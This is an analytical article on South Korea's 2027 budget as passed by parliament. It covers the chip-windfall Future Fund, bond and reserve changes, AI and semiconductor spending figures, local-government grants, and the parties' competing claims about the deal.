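The Future Fund will spend 6.4 trillion won less on programmes, largely because parliament moved 11 of them elsewhere. The general account will pay for the new child allowance and the grants for births and marriages, and the state's housing fund will pay for youth rental housing. The programmes that moved will still cost money, so the reduction is not a saving. Parliament also added five programmes to the Future Fund, including a 1 trillion won programme to repair old school buildings.

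Moving the family benefits to the general account partly addresses the objection that the government was using temporary revenue for lasting commitments. The benefits no longer depend directly on a fund financed by the chip boom. But the general account still has to borrow, so the government will have to pay for the benefits every year from ordinary taxes or new bonds.

The fund itself grew by 39.2 trillion won because it will also receive excess revenue from 2026. Its uses add up exactly to the new total:

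39.0 (programmes) + 17.5 (fewer bonds) + 15.8 (local governments) + 129.2 (reserves) = 201.5 trillion won

The support for local governments therefore seems to come out of the fund. It is less generous than it looks, because 10.8 trillion won of it is the share of 2026 excess revenue that local governments were already legally due. The other 5 trillion won would cover about a sixth of the roughly 31 trillion won they stood to lose under the government's proposal.

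The PPP had wanted the government to use the windfall to reduce debt. Under the deal, the government will sell 5 trillion won less in bonds than it proposed, which should reduce net sales of new bonds from 96.3 trillion won to about 91 trillion. The reserves will grow by 24.8 trillion won, so the government will still be borrowing and saving at the same time, and the gap between the two has widened. The extra cut in bonds explains only about half of the 10.3 trillion won fall in the debt forecast, so the government must have revised something else.

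The PPP gained more on parliamentary control. The 20 per cent limit now applies to a smaller amount of spending, so ministries can change at most about 7.8 trillion won without a vote, down from 13.6 trillion under the proposal. The limit does not apply when the government uses the fund's surplus to redeem bonds.

Experts interviewed by the news agency Newsis disagreed about the result. Some called it a reasonable compromise that kept money available for changing the economy and gave parliament more control. Hong Woo-hyung, an economist at Dongguk University, said 20 per cent was still a lot of money. He also objected to investing tax revenue in risky assets when the state could use it to repay debt or prepare for future pension costs.

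Kim Woo-cheol, who had criticised the reserve in November, was not satisfied with the new rule on redeeming bonds. He said it would make sense to save a surplus and repay debt with it later, but this government would be repaying debt with borrowed money. The state gains nothing by borrowing 10 trillion won and then using it to redeem 10 trillion won of bonds, but the rule is still useful because it lets the government shrink the reserve quickly if it decides it has saved too much.

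### What lawmakers added

Jobs, consumer finance and housing will receive a combined 2.9 trillion won, according to Oh's article on the government's website, *2027 budget of KRW 825T approved, targets help in everyday living* (2026). The parties also agreed on higher childcare payments for children up to age two, meals at daycare centres, debt relief for small businesses, food discounts and a record rise in allowances for veterans. In *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026), Korea Pro judged that the help for households could soften the effect of higher interest rates.

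Some of the additions were for projects in lawmakers' own constituencies. Koreans call these "note budgets", after the slips of paper on which members pass their requests to the negotiators. According to 현 (2026), in *반도체 세수 호황, 민원에 줄줄 샜다… 825조 예산 재정건전성 우려 [뉴스분석]*, both parties took part, and parliament increased the managed deficit.

If revenue stays as proposed, the 4.1 trillion won of extra spending would raise the managed deficit from about 3 trillion won to about 7 trillion, or 0.2 per cent of GDP. The parties agreed to pay for it from the Future Fund, whose savings do not count as revenue, so the deficit can grow while the government borrows less.

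Hwang Sung-hyun, an economist at Incheon National University, thought parliament had missed an opportunity. He said the state could have spent a little less in a year of such high tax revenue and used the difference to repay debt or save for later.

### What became of the 21.3 trillion won

The government has not published a final total for the three megaprojects and AI. In the two days after the vote, several ministries announced their own budgets, which cover parts of the plan. 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, reported the science ministry's amounts, and 박 (2026), in *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*, those of the industry ministry. The amount for AI research comes from 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*. In trillions of won:

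| Item | Proposal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry's AI budget | 9.42 | 9.4 |
| National AI model | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 GPUs for the model | 3.85 | Not published |
| Semiconductor special account | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Southwestern chip cluster | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| AI research, all ministries | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Physical AI | 3.1 | Not published |
| Power, water and land | 2.1 | Not published |
| The data centre industry | 0.5 | Not published |

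Several of these items overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

The lower figure for the national AI model is probably the proposed 4.675 trillion won rounded differently, rather than a cut. The science ministry now gives one combined figure for GPUs, data and specialists. Any change parliament made to the GPU purchase was small.

The science ministry's AI budget and the industry ministry's 2.1 trillion won share of the special account total 11.5 trillion won, more than half of the proposed 21.3 trillion. Parliament left these two items almost unchanged, so the final total is likely to be close to the proposal unless lawmakers made large cuts in the parts with no published figures. A year earlier they had cut the AI money by only 2 per cent, and this time they argued mainly about the Future Fund.

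#### Physical AI

For physical AI, the industry ministry has published only some of its programmes. In billions of won, the largest new ones for factories and robots are:

| Programme | 2027 |
|---|---|
| AI tools based on the know-how of skilled workers | 243.4 |
| Self-running factories | 119.3 |
| A national library of manufacturing data | 115.8 |
| AI factories and an AI model for manufacturing | 92.3 |
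| The robot industry | 41.0 |

Together they cost 612 billion won, about a fifth of the 3.1 trillion won the government proposed for physical AI. In September the government had announced 290 billion won for the programme on workers' know-how. Parliament may have cut that amount by 16 per cent, or the September figure may have included another ministry's share.

The industry ministry's spending on AI in manufacturing and on the megaprojects will more than double, to 3.7 trillion won. Its total budget is 13.43 trillion won, 171 billion more than it requested.

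#### Power and water

The climate and energy ministry will spend 5.06 trillion won on energy, nearly twice as much as in 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *[825조 슈퍼예산]기후부 25.2조 확정…반도체 전력·용수 확충, 전기차 43만대 지원*. One aim is to supply chip plants and other advanced industries. The amount also covers energy projects unrelated to chips, so it can't be compared with the 2.1 trillion won for power, water and land.

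#### Dependence on the chip windfall

The science ministry will receive 8.3 trillion won from the Future Fund, about a fifth of the fund's programme spending. The ministry's total budget will rise by 5.9 trillion won, from 23.8 trillion in 2026 to 29.7 trillion in 2027. If the new total includes the money from the fund, the ministry's other funding will fall by about 2.4 trillion won.

The ministry's growth would then depend entirely on the extra tax revenue. Money for the national AI model was in the fund's growth account from the start, and parliament does not appear to have moved it. If the extra tax revenue stops, a later government will have to draw on the reserve, find money in the ordinary budget or stop buying GPUs for the model.

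Total research spending will rise by 11 per cent to 39.4 trillion won, only about 75 billion less than the government proposed. The science ministry's spending on basic research, which some scientists had feared would be cut, will rise more slowly, by about 7 per cent, from 2.7 trillion won to 2.9 trillion.

#### Subsidies for factories outside Seoul

The industry ministry will also have 700 billion won for special subsidies to large companies that invest outside the Seoul area. This appears to be the programme Lee described in November, when he promised to pay up to half of such companies' equipment costs. At that rate, 700 billion won would support only 1.4 trillion won of equipment. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won in the southwest, so the subsidy would hardly affect their plans, though it could influence where a supplier builds.

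### How the parties described the result

The presidential office thanked both parties and praised parliament for meeting the deadline two years in a row. According to 조, Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party's leader, said the budget showed that the government and his party were determined to secure new sources of growth, help households and keep public finances sound.

The PPP also claimed success, saying it had cut deficit bonds by 5 trillion won, restored 10 trillion won of grants to local governments and secured money to reduce tuition at private universities. The first claim is correct. The second probably refers to the 10.8 trillion won from 2026, in which case the PPP was taking credit for money that local governments were already due.

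The Rebuilding Korea Party objected to how the two big parties had reached the deal. Its floor leader, Kim Joon-hyung, said that committee review of the Future Fund bill had effectively stopped, and that the negotiators had settled the rest in private without minutes.

His complaint is serious because the fund is so large and new. Between September and December it grew by almost a quarter, and 16 programmes moved in or out. The published agreement lists the results, but without minutes voters can't find out who asked for a change or why the others accepted it. The secrecy also makes it easier for lawmakers to add projects for their own constituencies.

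### What happens in 2027

Ministries can start spending on 1 January, but they do not receive the whole year's money at once. The budget ministry draws up a plan to release it quarter by quarter, and the cabinet and the president approve the plan. An industry ministry official said the ministry would begin spending early in the year.

Programmes that have already chosen their companies, such as the free "AI for Everyone" service, can start first. New research programmes usually take longer because ministries have to invite and review proposals before signing contracts.

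The main dates for AI and chips are:

- **December 2026:** the science ministry plans to open applications for the frontier AI project.
- **End of January 2027:** the last round of the older model competition ends.
- **February:** the ministry plans to name the competition's two finalists. It could also choose the companies for the frontier project, at the earliest.
- **First half of 2027:** the government hopes to designate the first special zones for the megaprojects, if parliament passes the law for them.
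- **During 2027:** the local government plans to start preparing land for the southwestern chip cluster at Gwangju.

The state therefore cannot invest in the frontier AI project before February, and the companies must still provide their matching money after that. The 10,000 GPUs are unlikely to be running before the second half of the year, unless the ministry orders them before choosing who will use them.

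The finance ministry will set up another investment vehicle in 2027, a 500 billion won strategic investment account at Korea Investment Corporation, the country's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Korea Herald's *Finance ministry sets 39 tr-won budget for 2027, up 13.5%* (2026). The ministry's own budget is 39 trillion won, the same as the Future Fund's programme spending, but the two amounts are unrelated.

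The Future Fund will fill gradually as the chipmakers pay their taxes in spring and in August and September. The excess revenue from 2026 gives the fund money earlier. Of the additional 39.2 trillion won, 15.8 trillion goes to local governments, and the remaining 23.4 trillion is enough to pay for about 60 per cent of the fund's programmes in 2027. If chip prices fell early in the year, the government could keep most of these programmes going for several months but would have much less to put into the reserve.
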